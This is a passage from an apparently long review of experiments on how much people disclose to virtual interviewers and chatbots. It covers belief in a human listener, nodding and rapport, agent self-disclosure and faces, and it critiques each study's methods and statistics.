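The researchers counted the words people spoke and the characteristics they named. They also rated how intimate the disappointments were, rating a wish to be wealthy, for example, as less intimate than a brother's suicide. People's beliefs about the virtual woman had no significant effect on any of these measures. The nodding nearly doubled the number of words but did not make the answers more intimate.

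Belief did affect one of the other measures. People who thought they were talking to a program felt *more* scared and ashamed afterward, the opposite of the USC result. The effect was about d = 0.5, larger than the corrected figure for fear in 2014. It may well be a fluke, because the researchers tested about 20 measures and one false positive is to be expected among that many. Still, the questions were about how people felt and didn't mention the interviewer, so they avoid the problem with the 2014 questionnaire.

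The other participant in the 2010 experiment was probably also less threatening than the observer in 2014. Participants heard that this person was a fellow volunteer who would see an animated character in place of the participant's own face. In an experiment with 90 people, Appel and colleagues instead told participants in the human condition that the other participant would see live video of them. Everyone answered the three questions from 2010 aloud, but some talked to a virtual woman and others read the questions in a chat window.

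Again, belief had no significant effect on how many words people used, how many characteristics they named or how intimate their disappointments were, and this time it did not affect their feelings either. The only difference was that people who believed they were interacting with another participant had a stronger sense of being with someone. Appel and colleagues warn that this may reflect the wording of the questions, which were about whether "the person" seemed conscious and alive.

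These two experiments are good evidence that believing no human is listening does not have a large effect on disclosure, but they could easily have missed a modest one. With 40 to 45 people in each group, an experiment will miss a true effect of d = 0.39 more than half the time.

An earlier study found that believing an interviewer was human affected people's behavior even though they reported no difference in their feelings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview over loudspeakers. All the students heard questions from the same distorted recording of a man's voice, but half were told that he was a live interviewer and half that the voice came from an intelligent program. Students smiled more at the supposed human and more often resumed talking when a silence followed their answer. Aharoni and Fridlund interpret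 both behaviors as impression management.

This fits with the 2014 finding about sadness. People seem to control their facial expressions more for a human listener, even one they can't see, than for a program. But the students' attempts to fill silences show that wanting to make a good impression can lead people to say more. A job applicant who keeps talking may be disclosing more, or only adding flattering detail.

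Only about a third of the students in the human condition said they believed the interviewer was human, while 90% of those in the program condition believed it was a program. Excluding the doubters, as the USC team did in its study, would have removed most of the human group. Aharoni and Fridlund kept them and still found differences, so a label may affect people who do not fully believe it.

A more recent experiment supports this. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, had 22 adults talk to two chatbots that followed the same script, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and felt they had disclosed more, as Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*.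 They also found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots.

The experiment was small, and each participant talked to both chatbots, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and acted accordingly. The topics, such as work, health and personal goals, were also fairly neutral, and someone who is not afraid to talk about work has little to gain from a listener that cannot judge. Even so, not all the results favored the human label. People's answers to the chatbot expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, so they may have written less to it but expressed their feelings more freely.

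### Less fear, but also less trust

*Digital Confessions* (2024), the largest of these experiments with 286 people, compared human and chatbot partners, each with either high or low empathy. People were less afraid of being judged by the chatbot, which supports the 2014 result, but they trusted the human more. The self-reported intimacy of their disclosures did not differ between the two.

| Experiment | Who the "human" was | Feelings with the "program" | Disclosure to the "program" |
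|---|---|---|---|
| USC, 2014 | A colleague of the experimenter, watching on a screen | Less fear of judgment | An observer judged people more willing |
| von der Pütten and colleagues | Another participant, who could not see their face | More scared and ashamed | No clear difference |
| Appel and colleagues | Another participant, watching live video | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| *Digital Confessions* | A human partner | Less fear of judgment, less trust | No difference in reported intimacy |
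| Warren-Smith and colleagues | A research assistant named Sam | Less comforted | Shorter but more emotional answers |

The USC experiment is the only one in the table that found more disclosure when people were told they were talking to a program. It also had the most intimidating human and asked some of the most sensitive questions. This may explain the difference, since a program can only remove fear that people would otherwise feel. Weisband and Kiesler's earlier finding that computer forms had a larger advantage for sensitive information is consistent with this. But the experiments also differed in how they measured disclosure, so the explanation is a guess. A better test would randomly vary both what people are told they are talking to and how sensitive the questions are.

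Whether a conversation partner is labeled human or AI can also affect how close people feel to it. In Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues' *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), participants felt closer to an AI they believed was human than to human partners.

In *Digital Confessions*, only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimately people disclosed, and a human partner can offer that too. Fear and trust had no direct effect, so there is little reason to conclude that lower fear and lower trust canceled each other out. In the USC experiment, both groups were told they would be anonymous, but only one was told that someone would be watching.

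## How does a virtual agent build rapport, and does rapport make people say more?

A virtual agent can build rapport by nodding at the right moments, asking follow-up questions and expressing sympathy, even if it understands almost nothing of what people say. People often talk longer to an agent that nods, but there is much less evidence that they tell it anything more intimate. Some agents also talk about themselves to encourage people to do the same, which has worked in several experiments and backfired in at least one.

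### Attention, positivity and coordination

The usual definition of rapport in this research comes from *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), which divides rapport into mutual attention, positivity and coordination. People in rapport focus on each other, feel friendly and take turns smoothly, with few awkward pauses. Any of these components can be missing. Old friends in a heated argument may be attentive and well coordinated without being friendly, and people crossing a busy street coordinate their movements without any interest in each other.

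Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also suggested that people expect friendliness and attention at a first meeting but forgive some awkwardness. Later they care more about coordination, or how smoothly the conversation runs. The two researchers predicted this from theories of how relationships develop and did not measure it. If they are right, it helps designers, because most experiments with virtual agents last a single session, and friendliness and attention are easier to fake than coordination. Someone who smiles and nods without feeling any warmth or interest can still make the other person feel rapport, but coordination depends on seeing things from the other person's point of view.

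### The Rapport Agent

In 2006, researchers at the University of Southern California tested how much rapport an agent could create without understanding what people said. *Virtual Rapport*, by Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, describes the Rapport Agent, a virtual human that listens silently while someone tells a story.

A stereo camera tracks the speaker's head, and software detects nods, shakes and changes in gaze. Because the speaker sits in a fixed chair, the software can also detect leaning from the position of the head. A microphone records the voice, and the software measures its loudness and, every 20 milliseconds, its pitch. Changes in pitch, such as a drop, help the software find moments when a human listener would typically nod or say "mhm".

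Rules then turn each signal into a movement. *Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) lists the main rules.

| What the speaker does | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Changes pitch in a way that invites a response | Nods |
| Speaks louder | Nods |
| Asks a question | Nods |
| Falls silent | Looks up or straight ahead |
| Shifts posture | Copies the shift |
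| Looks away | Looks away too |
| Nods or shakes their head | Copies the movement |

An earlier version always responded to a signal in the same way, which made people feel they were talking to a robot, so the designers made the responses partly random. When the speaker's pitch is a cue for a response, for example, the agent might nod with a probability of 0.6 or look up with a probability of 0.2. Designers can also limit how many movements the agent makes in a given time.

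To test the agent, the researchers had 28 employees of their institute watch a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon and describe it to a figure on a screen. The participants believed the figure copied the movements of a human listener behind a partition, but the Rapport Agent controlled it for 16 of them. The other 12 saw a figure that turned its head and shifted its posture at random times, and never nodded.

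People told longer stories to the Rapport Agent than to the figure that never nodded. The medians were 189 seconds and 432 words, compared with 99 seconds and 300 words. They also spoke more fluently to the agent, with about 8 "ums" and other stumbles per minute instead of 13. Two people who saw the other figure said they had deliberately kept their stories short because the listener seemed uninterested. Some people who talked to the Rapport Agent asked whether it had understood so far and continued only after it nodded.

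Even so, only about 30% of the people who talked to the Rapport Agent said they felt a connection with their listener, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so the agent's effect on how people talked was clearer than its effect on how they felt.

The researchers later added a group who told the story to a person sitting opposite them. On average, people used 481 words with the Rapport Agent, 289 with the person and 273 with the figure that never nodded. This does not show that virtual listeners are better than human ones, because the researchers did not assign people to the face-to-face group at random and the groups were tiny. The average counts, such as the number of words or "ums", are all multiples of 1/8, 1/9 or 1/6, which suggests that the groups had only 8, 9 and 6 storytellers. The Rapport Agent also nodded far more often than the human listeners,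 which may have encouraged people to keep talking.

Copying a speaker's movements without understanding them can also disrupt the conversation. One woman moved her head slightly as she said that Sylvester was dressed as a bellhop. The software misclassified this as a head shake, so the agent shook its head in return. She seems to have thought that it disagreed with her. She stopped, insisted "YES", and lost track of what she was saying.

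### Does the timing of a nod matter?

The figure that never nodded gave less feedback than the Rapport Agent, and gave it at the wrong times. If only the amount matters, designers could drop the camera and microphone and have the agent nod at random. In *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007) tested whether timing also matters. Some speakers received contingent feedback, timed to their own speech and movements. Others saw a recording of the feedback the agent had given an earlier speaker, which contained the same movements but didn't match what the current speaker was doing.

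Other participants talked to a human listener, either face to face or through an avatar that copied the listener's head movements and posture. All participants retold two clips from a sexual harassment training video. Everyone who saw a figure on a screen thought it represented a person.

| Listener | Felt rapport (0 to 8) | Words | Stumbles per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 5.53 | 319 | 5.9 |
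| Agent with contingent feedback | 5.04 | 345 | 7.4 |
| Agent with replayed feedback | 4.79 | 403 | 8.3 |
| Avatar copying a person | 4.46 | 353 | 8.4 |

Felt rapport differed significantly only between the person and the avatar that copied a person. Gratch and colleagues had 20 to 24 speakers in each group and could easily have missed a real difference, so their conclusion that the agent was as good as a human listener at creating rapport is too strong. Speakers also rated the agent as less trustworthy than the person.

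The avatar probably did badly because it could show only some of a real person's movements. It couldn't show facial expressions, which human listeners often use instead of nodding.

To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers compared 12 speakers who received responsive feedback with 12 who saw recordings of that same feedback. The first group stumbled about half as often (12 times instead of 22) but also used fewer words (299 instead of 459). The difference was much smaller per hundred words, at 3.9 stumbles instead of 4.8. The researchers report no significant difference in how much rapport the speakers felt.

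In 2006 the researchers had taken longer stories as a sign that people were engaged, but here people told shorter stories when the feedback was better timed. A nod can encourage someone to say more, or it can show that the listener has understood and they needn't repeat themselves. If rapport can either raise or lower the number of words, word count is a poor measure of it.

None of these speakers were talking about themselves, and they all thought a person was listening. The 2010 experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues did ask personal questions, and the listener's nodding made participants talk more but did not make their answers more intimate.

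### How Ellie conducts an interview

An interviewer has to do more than nod, so Ellie, the virtual human in the 2014 experiment on belief, asks questions, follows them up and expresses sympathy. DeVault, Artstein and colleagues (2014) explain in *SimSensei Kiosk* how they developed Ellie in three stages.

The researchers began by recording 120 face-to-face interviews about psychological distress. Besides asking questions, the human interviewers showed surprise and sympathy, and asked for more detail when people seemed ready to give it.

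Next, the same interviewers operated Ellie from behind the scenes for 140 participants. One chose Ellie's words and another chose its gestures, because a single operator could not manage both. Ellie's 191 lines included 87 questions, 26 prompts to continue (such as "could you tell me more about that?") and 25 expressions of empathy (such as "I'm sorry").

The researchers then looked for patterns in what the operators had said after different kinds of answers and turned them into rules for an automatic version. They also used the recorded interviews to train software to recognize particular answers, such as people saying that they are close to their family.

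Some of the operators' skill was too hard to automate. They said "wow!" in response to surprising answers, but doing this reliably takes a lot of knowledge about the world, so the automatic Ellie never does it. The operators also sensed when a prompt would lead someone to open up, whereas the automatic Ellie's prompts depend largely on how long the person's answer lasted. While the person is talking, the automatic Ellie only nods and smiles, because the designers thought that showing the wrong expression would be worse than showing no expression.

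The automatic version has about 100 lines, including 60 main questions. It asks the questions mostly in a fixed order, in three phases that build rapport, cover symptoms and then lighten the mood.

To decide whether to express sympathy, the program estimates how positive or negative an answer is. It looks up each word in a dictionary that gives positive and negative scores for the word's different meanings, and calculates

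word score = average of (positive score − negative score).

Suppose a word has two meanings in the dictionary, both with a positive score of 0, and with negative scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The word's score is then (−0.5 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.375. The program averages the scores of all the words in the answer, and treats the answer as negative if the average is low enough and positive if it is high enough. It treats answers of one or two words, and answers containing a negation such as "not", as neutral because it often misclassifies them.

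Suppose Ellie asks someone how they have been sleeping, and they say, "Not well." The answer takes one second, under the four-second limit for this question, so Ellie asks, "Can you tell me about that?" It doesn't express sympathy yet because the program counts such a short answer as neutral. The person then explains that they lie awake dreading work and feel exhausted and miserable. These words lower the average, so Ellie says, "I'm sorry." But if someone said that their father's funeral was beautiful and that everyone had been kind and loving, the average might be high enough for Ellie to say, "That's great."

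Follow-up questions probably do the most to draw people out. In a real session, one participant answered a question about how they had been feeling with "Not good at all". Ellie then asked for more, a request that required no understanding of the participant's situation. The participant said that they had recently left prison, felt that their life was not where it should be and sometimes felt sorry for themselves.

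### Did people feel more rapport with Ellie?

DeVault and colleagues gave the same rapport questionnaire to participants at all three stages. The average score was 74.4 for face-to-face interviews, 80.7 when operators controlled Ellie and 75.4 when Ellie was automatic. Scores were significantly higher for the operator-controlled Ellie than for the automatic version (d = 0.42) and the face-to-face interviews (d = 0.53). The difference between the automatic version and the face-to-face interviews was not significant.

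Everyone who talked to Ellie in this comparison had heard that it was automatic, even when people were operating it. Rapport was therefore highest when people chose what Ellie said but participants believed no human was there. We would expect this if people respond well to good listening and also relax when they think nobody can judge them.

However, the researchers did not assign people to the three kinds of interview at random. They recruited a new group for each stage, and the face-to-face group was older and had more men than the group that talked to the operated Ellie. The face-to-face interviewers had no fixed script, so they may have asked about different things.

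The study also asked people how much they had disclosed rather than measuring it. About 79% of those who talked to the operated Ellie agreed that they had shared a lot of personal information, compared with 68% for the automatic version, but the difference in average ratings was not significant. People were about equally willing to share information with either version, although they rated the operated Ellie a better listener. If the operators created more rapport, it had no clear effect on how much people thought they had told Ellie.

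### Small talk and stories about oneself

Timothy Bickmore and his colleagues developed relational agents, which are designed to build a relationship with the user while helping them with a goal such as exercising more. Their agents combine attentive body language with small talk, expressions of empathy and reciprocal self-disclosure, in which the agent reveals something about itself to encourage the user to do the same. According to DeVault and colleagues, these techniques increase self-disclosure, rapport and trust, but it is hard to tell which ones help when an agent uses them all at once.

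Reciprocal disclosure is the easiest to test separately. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) studied it using a computer that interviewed consumers through text alone. People were more likely to reveal intimate information if the computer first revealed something about itself. The interviews also worked better when they began with casual questions and gradually became more intimate, as social penetration theory predicts.

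In *People Like Virtual Counselors That Highly-Disclose About Themselves*, Kang and Gratch adapted this method for a virtual counselor that nodded like the Rapport Agent. The counselor asked 57 people ten questions, starting with their age and ending with the last time they were sexually aroused. With some participants, it revealed something about itself before every question; with others, it did so only before the first three, or not at all.

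The counselor talked about itself as a machine. Before asking about death, for example, it said that a newer agent would probably replace it in a year or two, and before asking what people felt guilty about, it said that it sometimes crashed at the worst possible moment. The researchers chose these stories partly to avoid the ethical problems of having a machine invent a human past.

People liked the counselor more when it talked about itself. On a scale from 1 to 8, they rated it 4.3 on average when it did so before every question, 4.1 when it did so only before the first three, and 2.6 when it never did. A few remarks at the start were apparently enough to make it much more likable.

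The effect on disclosure was narrower. When the counselor revealed the most about itself, people made more remarks of medium intimacy, but the number of highly intimate remarks did not differ significantly. Medium intimacy was not very intimate. Kang and Gratch (2014), in *Exploring users' social responses to computer counseling interviewers' behavior*, give "I like to go shopping" as an example, and feeling guilty about cheating on a girlfriend as an example of high intimacy.

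The 2014 paper describes a larger experiment, with 171 people, that varied how much the interviewer revealed about itself and how it behaved. Some participants talked to an agent that nodded, some to one that did not, and some only heard a voice. People again made more remarks of medium intimacy when the interviewer nodded and revealed a lot about itself. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the first experiment is almost certainly part of the second. The two papers report identical figures for how closely the raters agreed, and the first experiment's 57 participants are exactly a third of 171.

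*Knowing me, knowing you* reports a similar result with a human experimenter, from a pilot study of an online survey. Participants who read personal information about the experimenter before answering six open questions wrote more about themselves than those who had not, but raters did not find their answers significantly more intimate.

Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues found in 2020 that people disclosed more to a journaling chatbot when it disclosed things about itself, according to *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026). Oh and colleagues add that the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosures seem relevant and appropriate.

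### A robot that talked too much about itself

Pineda, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Small Talk to Rapport*, found the opposite effect with a robot arm. Their group had previously found that small talk from such an arm could improve people's rapport with it. In this experiment, 50 people sorted plastic pipe fittings for about 17 minutes while the arm sorted pipes beside them and chatted using a language model. The robot revealed little about itself to half of them, and to the other half it often mentioned invented experiences and invented conversations with other people.

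The more talkative robot disclosed something in nearly half of its remarks, compared with fewer than a fifth for the other. People used about as many words with both robots, but they disclosed less to the more talkative one, and their remarks to it were less personal. They also felt they had worked less well with it as a team.

People disclosed less to the talkative robot than to the reserved one mainly when they spoke unprompted. When the robot's last remark called for a response, they disclosed nearly as much to the talkative robot. If the researchers coded their statistical model in the usual way, the talkative robot reduced the odds of a more personal remark by about 37% in the first case and about 1% in the second. As with Ellie's follow-up questions, asking seems to have elicited disclosure more reliably than sharing did.

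The result is not very secure. The difference in how personally people spoke only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). The questionnaire results come from models with at least eight predictors for 50 people. The researchers chose these models by adding and removing predictors until the fit was best, which tends to make effects look larger and more certain than they are.

Pineda and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the result. People may find it odd for an industrial arm to talk about its life, they may think its disclosures are not genuine, or they may worry about what it will do with theirs.

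Interviews after the task provide some support for the last two. One participant refused to answer questions about hobbies and favorite colors because a robot has neither, so there could be no real exchange. That participant had the reserved robot, so the problem is not limited to robots that disclose a lot. Some participants with the talkative robot felt that it had not really told them anything about itself, and one said that it ran out of details when asked for more.

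The worry about privacy arose because the researchers made the robot disclose more by having it tell people what others had supposedly said to it. One participant said they stopped talking because they expected the robot to repeat their words to another worker. A human colleague who passed on other people's conversations would have the same effect, so the experiment may show that people avoid confiding in a gossip rather than that they dislike a robot that talks about itself.

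### Someone with the same problem

A life story may work better if it relates to the user's worries. Oh and colleagues tested this with a chatbot with an invented human past. It asked users about a career concern, generated five characters who had faced a similar problem, and let users choose one to talk to. A computer science student worried about finding work might choose a recent graduate who had struggled to get into AI research.

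The researchers recruited 210 people and analyzed the answers of 170, after excluding those who failed an attention check or went off topic. Some had talked to the matched character, some to an ordinary chatbot, and some to a chatbot that made brief, generic disclosures such as "I've felt that too". People felt the most rapport with the matched character, and the generic disclosures increased rapport only a little.

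Oh and colleagues also used a language model to rate the depth of self-disclosure in each remark. After the matched character made a deep disclosure, the user's next remark was also deep 62% of the time, compared with 25% after the character's other remarks. With the generic chatbot, the two rates were about the same, at 43% and 45%.

This suggests that people reciprocate when a story is relevant, but not that they disclose more overall. With the ordinary chatbot, which made no deep disclosures, 38% of users' replies were deep, more than the 25% that followed the matched character's other remarks. If the matched character made deep disclosures in a share s of its remarks, the overall share of deep replies would be

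0.25 + 0.37 × s.

This exceeds 38% only if s is more than about a third. People may also have already been talking about something personal, which would make deep remarks from both sides more likely without one side's remarks causing the other's.

Only people with the matched character could choose their character, and having that choice may alone have made the conversation feel more relevant. A fairer comparison would let everyone choose a character but match only some of the characters to the user's concern.

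### Does the story have to be true?

People do not seem to need an agent's story to be true. The matched characters were invented, and participants who had just picked one from a list of five had good reason to know this. Kang and Gratch describe another experiment, in which Bickmore and colleagues gave a virtual exercise counselor a fictional human life story. People enjoyed talking to it more when it told the story as its own than as someone else's. People can enjoy and respond to a story without believing it, as they do with novels.

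A story needs to make sense coming from the agent that tells it. A counselor on a screen can plausibly say that it crashes or that a newer model will replace it. A chatbot playing a character can have had a difficult first job, because the user has agreed to the fiction. The robot arm had no such role, and it could not answer when people asked for more detail. But none of these experiments gave the same story to a robot arm, a virtual human and a chatbot, so it is hard to say how much the agent's form matters.

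The story must also not make people doubt that the agent will keep what they say private. Kang and Gratch's counselor came close to making the robot arm's mistake. Just before asking about sexual arousal, it said that someone had come in a few weeks earlier and talked about "his very intimate problems", but it did not say what they were. This may have reassured people that others had confided in it too, whereas the robot arm gave them examples of what it might repeat.

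Giving a chatbot an invented human past is also risky when it works well. Oh and colleagues warn that in areas such as mental health or trauma recovery, a chatbot that claims to have had the same experience could lead people to trust it too much or delay getting professional help. They tested theirs on career problems partly because the stakes were lower. Someone who is grieving may take more comfort from a chatbot that claims to have lost a parent too, but may feel deceived when they remember that it never had one.

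## Do rapport and a face add anything to anonymity?

Rapport may increase disclosure slightly beyond what anonymity achieves, but a face can reduce it. In two studies, soldiers and veterans reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a friendly virtual interviewer than on an anonymous form, although the way the interviewer asked the questions may explain the difference. In studies comparing interviewers with and without a face, people usually disclosed at least as much about sensitive topics to the faceless interviewer.

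### A virtual interviewer and an anonymous form

If privacy were all that mattered, people would disclose as much on an anonymous form as to a virtual human. Lucas and colleagues tested this with the three questions about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from the US military's health questionnaire for returning troops. Privacy did seem to matter to soldiers, because in an earlier study by other researchers, those who volunteered to answer the questionnaire anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the official results showed.

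The first study took place in 2013 with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. They answered the three questions on the official form, which went into their military record, and allowed the researchers to see their answers. Within two days, they answered the same questions again alone in a private room, ticking yes or no on a computer under a code number. A virtual human then interviewed them in the same room, working the three questions into a longer conversation like Ellie's, with nods, sympathy and requests to say more. Two coders later decided from the recordings whether each person had described each symptom.

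Technical failures removed five people, which left 24.

| Method | Average symptoms reported (out of 3) | Total for all 24 people |
|---|---|---|
| Official form | 0.25 | 6 |
| Anonymous form | 0.33 | 8 |
| Virtual interviewer | 0.79 | 19 |

The virtual interviewer's figure was significantly higher than the official form's (p = 0.01) and the anonymous form's (p = 0.04). But the difference between 8 and 19 is only 11 answers, which could have come from as few as four people.

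Anonymity on its own made almost no difference here, which is surprising given the earlier research. The study may have been too small to detect an effect. Participants may also have doubted that the form was anonymous, since they had just given the same researchers access to their official records. The interview was, if anything, less private than the anonymous form, because the researchers filmed it. So privacy probably doesn't explain why people reported more symptoms to the interviewer.

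For the second study, Lucas and colleagues recruited current and former service members, some through Craigslist, and dropped the official form. The 126 people who completed both remaining assessments reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the virtual interviewer and 1.05 on the anonymous form. The difference, about one extra symptom for every six people, was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08).

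These participants had also filled in a longer PTSD questionnaire. Those who scored below the median on it reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form, a clear difference. Those who scored above the median reported 1.92 to the interviewer and 1.95 on the form. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual interviewer could detect people whom ordinary screening misses because they play down their symptoms on questionnaires.

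But splitting people this way probably exaggerates the contrast. Someone who plays down symptoms in writing, or who rushes through questionnaires ticking "no", will score low on both the long questionnaire and the short form. The low-scoring half will therefore include many people whose answers on the form were unusually low, and who will tend to report more in any other format. In the high-scoring half, the effect is reversed and could hide a real increase. The interviewer may have raised reports slightly in both groups.

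The second study also provides little evidence about people whose careers are at stake. Judging from the standard errors, only about 17 of the 126 participants were on active duty. They reported an average of 0.16 symptoms across the two methods, compared with 1.27 for veterans. They may have been healthier, or unwilling to admit symptoms to anyone or anything connected with the military. The virtual interviewer did not seem to help them more or less than it helped veterans, but the study had too few active-duty participants to detect much of a difference.

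### Was it rapport?

Lucas and colleagues conclude that rapport increases disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity. They acknowledge two other possible explanations, and both are serious.

The interviewer asked open questions, while the form required a yes or no. In the first study, the wording also differed. The official question was whether a frightening, horrible or upsetting experience had left people constantly on guard, watchful or easily startled in the past month. The interviewer asked about "any times recently when you felt jumpy or easily startled", which many healthy people could answer with an example.

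The second study used the interviewer's wording for both methods, but people still ticked a box on the form and answered aloud in the interview. Someone who would tick "no" may search for an example when asked to talk about any times they avoided reminders of the past. The coders then had to judge whether the example was a symptom, and they counted one participant's remark about trying to leave situations early and not talk to "those people". This could be a sign of trauma or a dislike of parties. The two coders agreed on every answer, so they were applying the same standard, but participants might not have applied it to themselves.

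The other explanation is that everyone completed the anonymous form before the interview, so they had already thought about the questions once when the interviewer asked them. Lucas and colleagues point out that some people in the first study completed the official form last, and that people still reported the fewest symptoms on it. But people had good reason to hold back on the official form whenever they completed it, so this does not rule out that order affected their answers on the anonymous form and in the interview.

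Follow-up questions make the effect of rapport harder to isolate. When an interviewer asks "Can you tell me more about that?", people get a second chance to mention a symptom. Such questions are part of how Ellie builds rapport, but they may work without warmth, and a form could also include a request for an example. In a better test, everyone would get the same open questions, asked in the same way, and the only difference would be whether the interviewer nodded and sympathized. The 2010 experiment by von der Pütten and colleagues came close to this for nodding, and found no gain in intimacy.

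It is also unclear whether the higher symptom counts are more accurate, because Lucas and colleagues did not compare the answers with a clinician's independent diagnosis. If soldiers hide symptoms on the official form, as seems likely, the interviewer's total of 19 in the first study may be closer to the truth than the form's 6. The extra symptoms in the second study are more doubtful because they came mostly from people whose other answers gave little sign of PTSD. A clinic may accept some false alarms to miss fewer cases, but they would distort a researcher's estimate of how common PTSD is.

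### Would people rather talk to a virtual human than to a person?

The military studies had no human interviewer, so they can't show whether people would have disclosed less to a person. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Matthew Pickard and others, in which people were more comfortable disclosing to an automated virtual human than to its human counterpart.

When the choice is hypothetical, people tend to choose a human over an avatar. In *Don't send an avatar to do a human's job*, Hsu, Gross and Hayne (2022) asked 296 adults whether they would rather discuss each of 41 topics, some much more embarrassing than others, with a person or an avatar. Participants preferred a person regardless of the topic. But according to the University of Otago (2021), where the research took place, the avatar became more popular for the most embarrassing topics, which included having committed a crime,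 erectile dysfunction and "smelly private parts". Both findings can be true if people strongly prefer a person for ordinary worries but only slightly for the most embarrassing ones.

These are predictions by people who may never have confided in an avatar. People who prefer a human also won't necessarily tell one more. For example, a patient may want a doctor's sympathy but be too embarrassed to describe the problem.

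### Taking away the face

A virtual human differs from a form in several ways, including its voice, its questions and its face. Survey researchers have isolated the effect of the face by comparing a face and voice with a voice alone.

Lind, Schober and colleagues (2013), in *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, interviewed 235 people in a laboratory. Some answered a human interviewer face to face. Others heard recorded questions from a computer that showed either no face or one of two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. The same person conducted the face-to-face interviews, recorded the questions and supplied the facial movements for the animations, so differences in voice or manner between interviewers could not explain the results.

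For most of the sensitive questions the researchers examined, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to the human interviewer or either animated face. All three computer versions spared people from answering to a person. If only that mattered, the animated interviewers should have drawn as much disclosure as the voice.

However, the researchers compared the animated interviewers only on ten questions that had already shown a difference between the voice and the human interviewer, usually in favor of the voice. This probably exaggerates the voice's advantage. If the voice-only group happened to include more heavy drinkers, a question about drinking would be more likely to be among the ten. That group would also report more drinking than the people who saw an animated face, even if faces had no effect.

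In *Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews*, Pickard and Roster (2020) reached a similar result with open-ended questions. They randomly assigned 158 students to a voice without a face, a virtual human or a human interviewer, and measured disclosure with self-reports and ratings by trained judges. Students disclosed more to the voice than to the two interviewers with faces, and disclosure to the virtual human and the person did not differ significantly. Pickard and Roster conclude that the mere presence of a human face can inhibit disclosure.

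The experiment's main result compares the voice with the virtual and human interviewers combined, so the human interviewer may account for much of the difference. With about 53 students in each group, the experiment would also miss a true difference of d = 0.4 between the virtual and human interviewers about half the time. Still, if a virtual face inhibits people, they must stay somewhat cautious even when they believe no human is listening, as the theory of computers as social actors would predict.

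It is less clear whether a face matters when the listener is human. Oates and colleagues asked participants in their seven kinds of online interview to rate how much sensitive information they had disclosed, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds. If faces strongly inhibited disclosure, we would expect less of it by video than by audio or text. But the groups were small, and people may misjudge how much they have held back.

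Averages may also hide large differences between people. Conrad and colleagues (2015), in *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, report that participants in Lind and colleagues' experiment had opposite emotional reactions to the same animated interviewer, and that these reactions were related to how willing they were to disclose.

In Conrad and colleagues' own experiment, people smiled more at virtual interviewers with more facial movement and acknowledged what the interviewers said more often, but felt less comfortable with them and found them less natural. A researcher who judged rapport by smiles alone would have concluded that the livelier face was better, although some of the smiles may have been nervous.

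### A better conversation, fewer drinks

A chatbot without a face can seem human if its replies are relevant to what people say. In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) tested how a face and relevant replies affected what students said about alcohol.

The researchers analyzed answers from 165 American students, who averaged about 21 years old. Some talked to a man in professional clothes, some filled in an online survey, and the rest typed to a chatbot. The chatbot had an animated face for some students and none for others. It began with small talk, giving either relevant or generic replies. If a student mentioned hiking, for example, the relevant version said it had wanted to try hiking for a while and asked when the student had started. The generic version asked what else the student enjoyed. Both versions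 then asked the same questions.

| Who or what asked | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Person, face to face | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Chatbot with relevant replies | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot with generic replies | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Online survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |

The chatbot's face had no significant effect. This only weakly contradicts the results with animated interviewers, because the face was a short animation that repeated regardless of what the student typed, so students may not have felt that it was watching them.

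Students who had received relevant replies reported significantly fewer days of drunkenness, although the difference in drinks per week could easily be due to chance. Questions about exercise and eating fruit and vegetables produced no significant differences, as we would expect if students adjusted only the answers that might embarrass them.

Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that a more capable chatbot obtains less accurate information, but they had no independent record of how much students drank. The number of days drunk reported to the chatbot with relevant replies almost exactly matched the survey figure, while the number reported to the chatbot with generic replies was much higher. Answers to the generic chatbot also varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.8 days instead of 3.0. A few students may have typed absurd numbers because the generic replies were clearly not based on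 their answers, or they may have boasted about their drinking. If so, the relevant replies made students take the questions more seriously rather than hide the truth.

Making a chatbot more humanlike can also lead people both to disclose more and to distort their answers more. Rhim and colleagues (2022), in *Application of humanization to survey chatbots*, gave 59 middle-school-age adolescents either a basic survey chatbot or one that introduced itself, called them by name, varied the speed of its replies and repeated parts of their answers. Those who used the second chatbot spent longer on the survey, enjoyed it more and disclosed more about themselves, but their answers also showed more social desirability bias.

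This is possible because people can say more about themselves while choosing details that make them look good. A teenager might describe a fight with a friend in detail but leave out who started it. The chatbot's use of names may also have reminded people that their answers were not anonymous. Rhim and colleagues tested all four techniques together, so one may have increased disclosure and another may have increased the bias.

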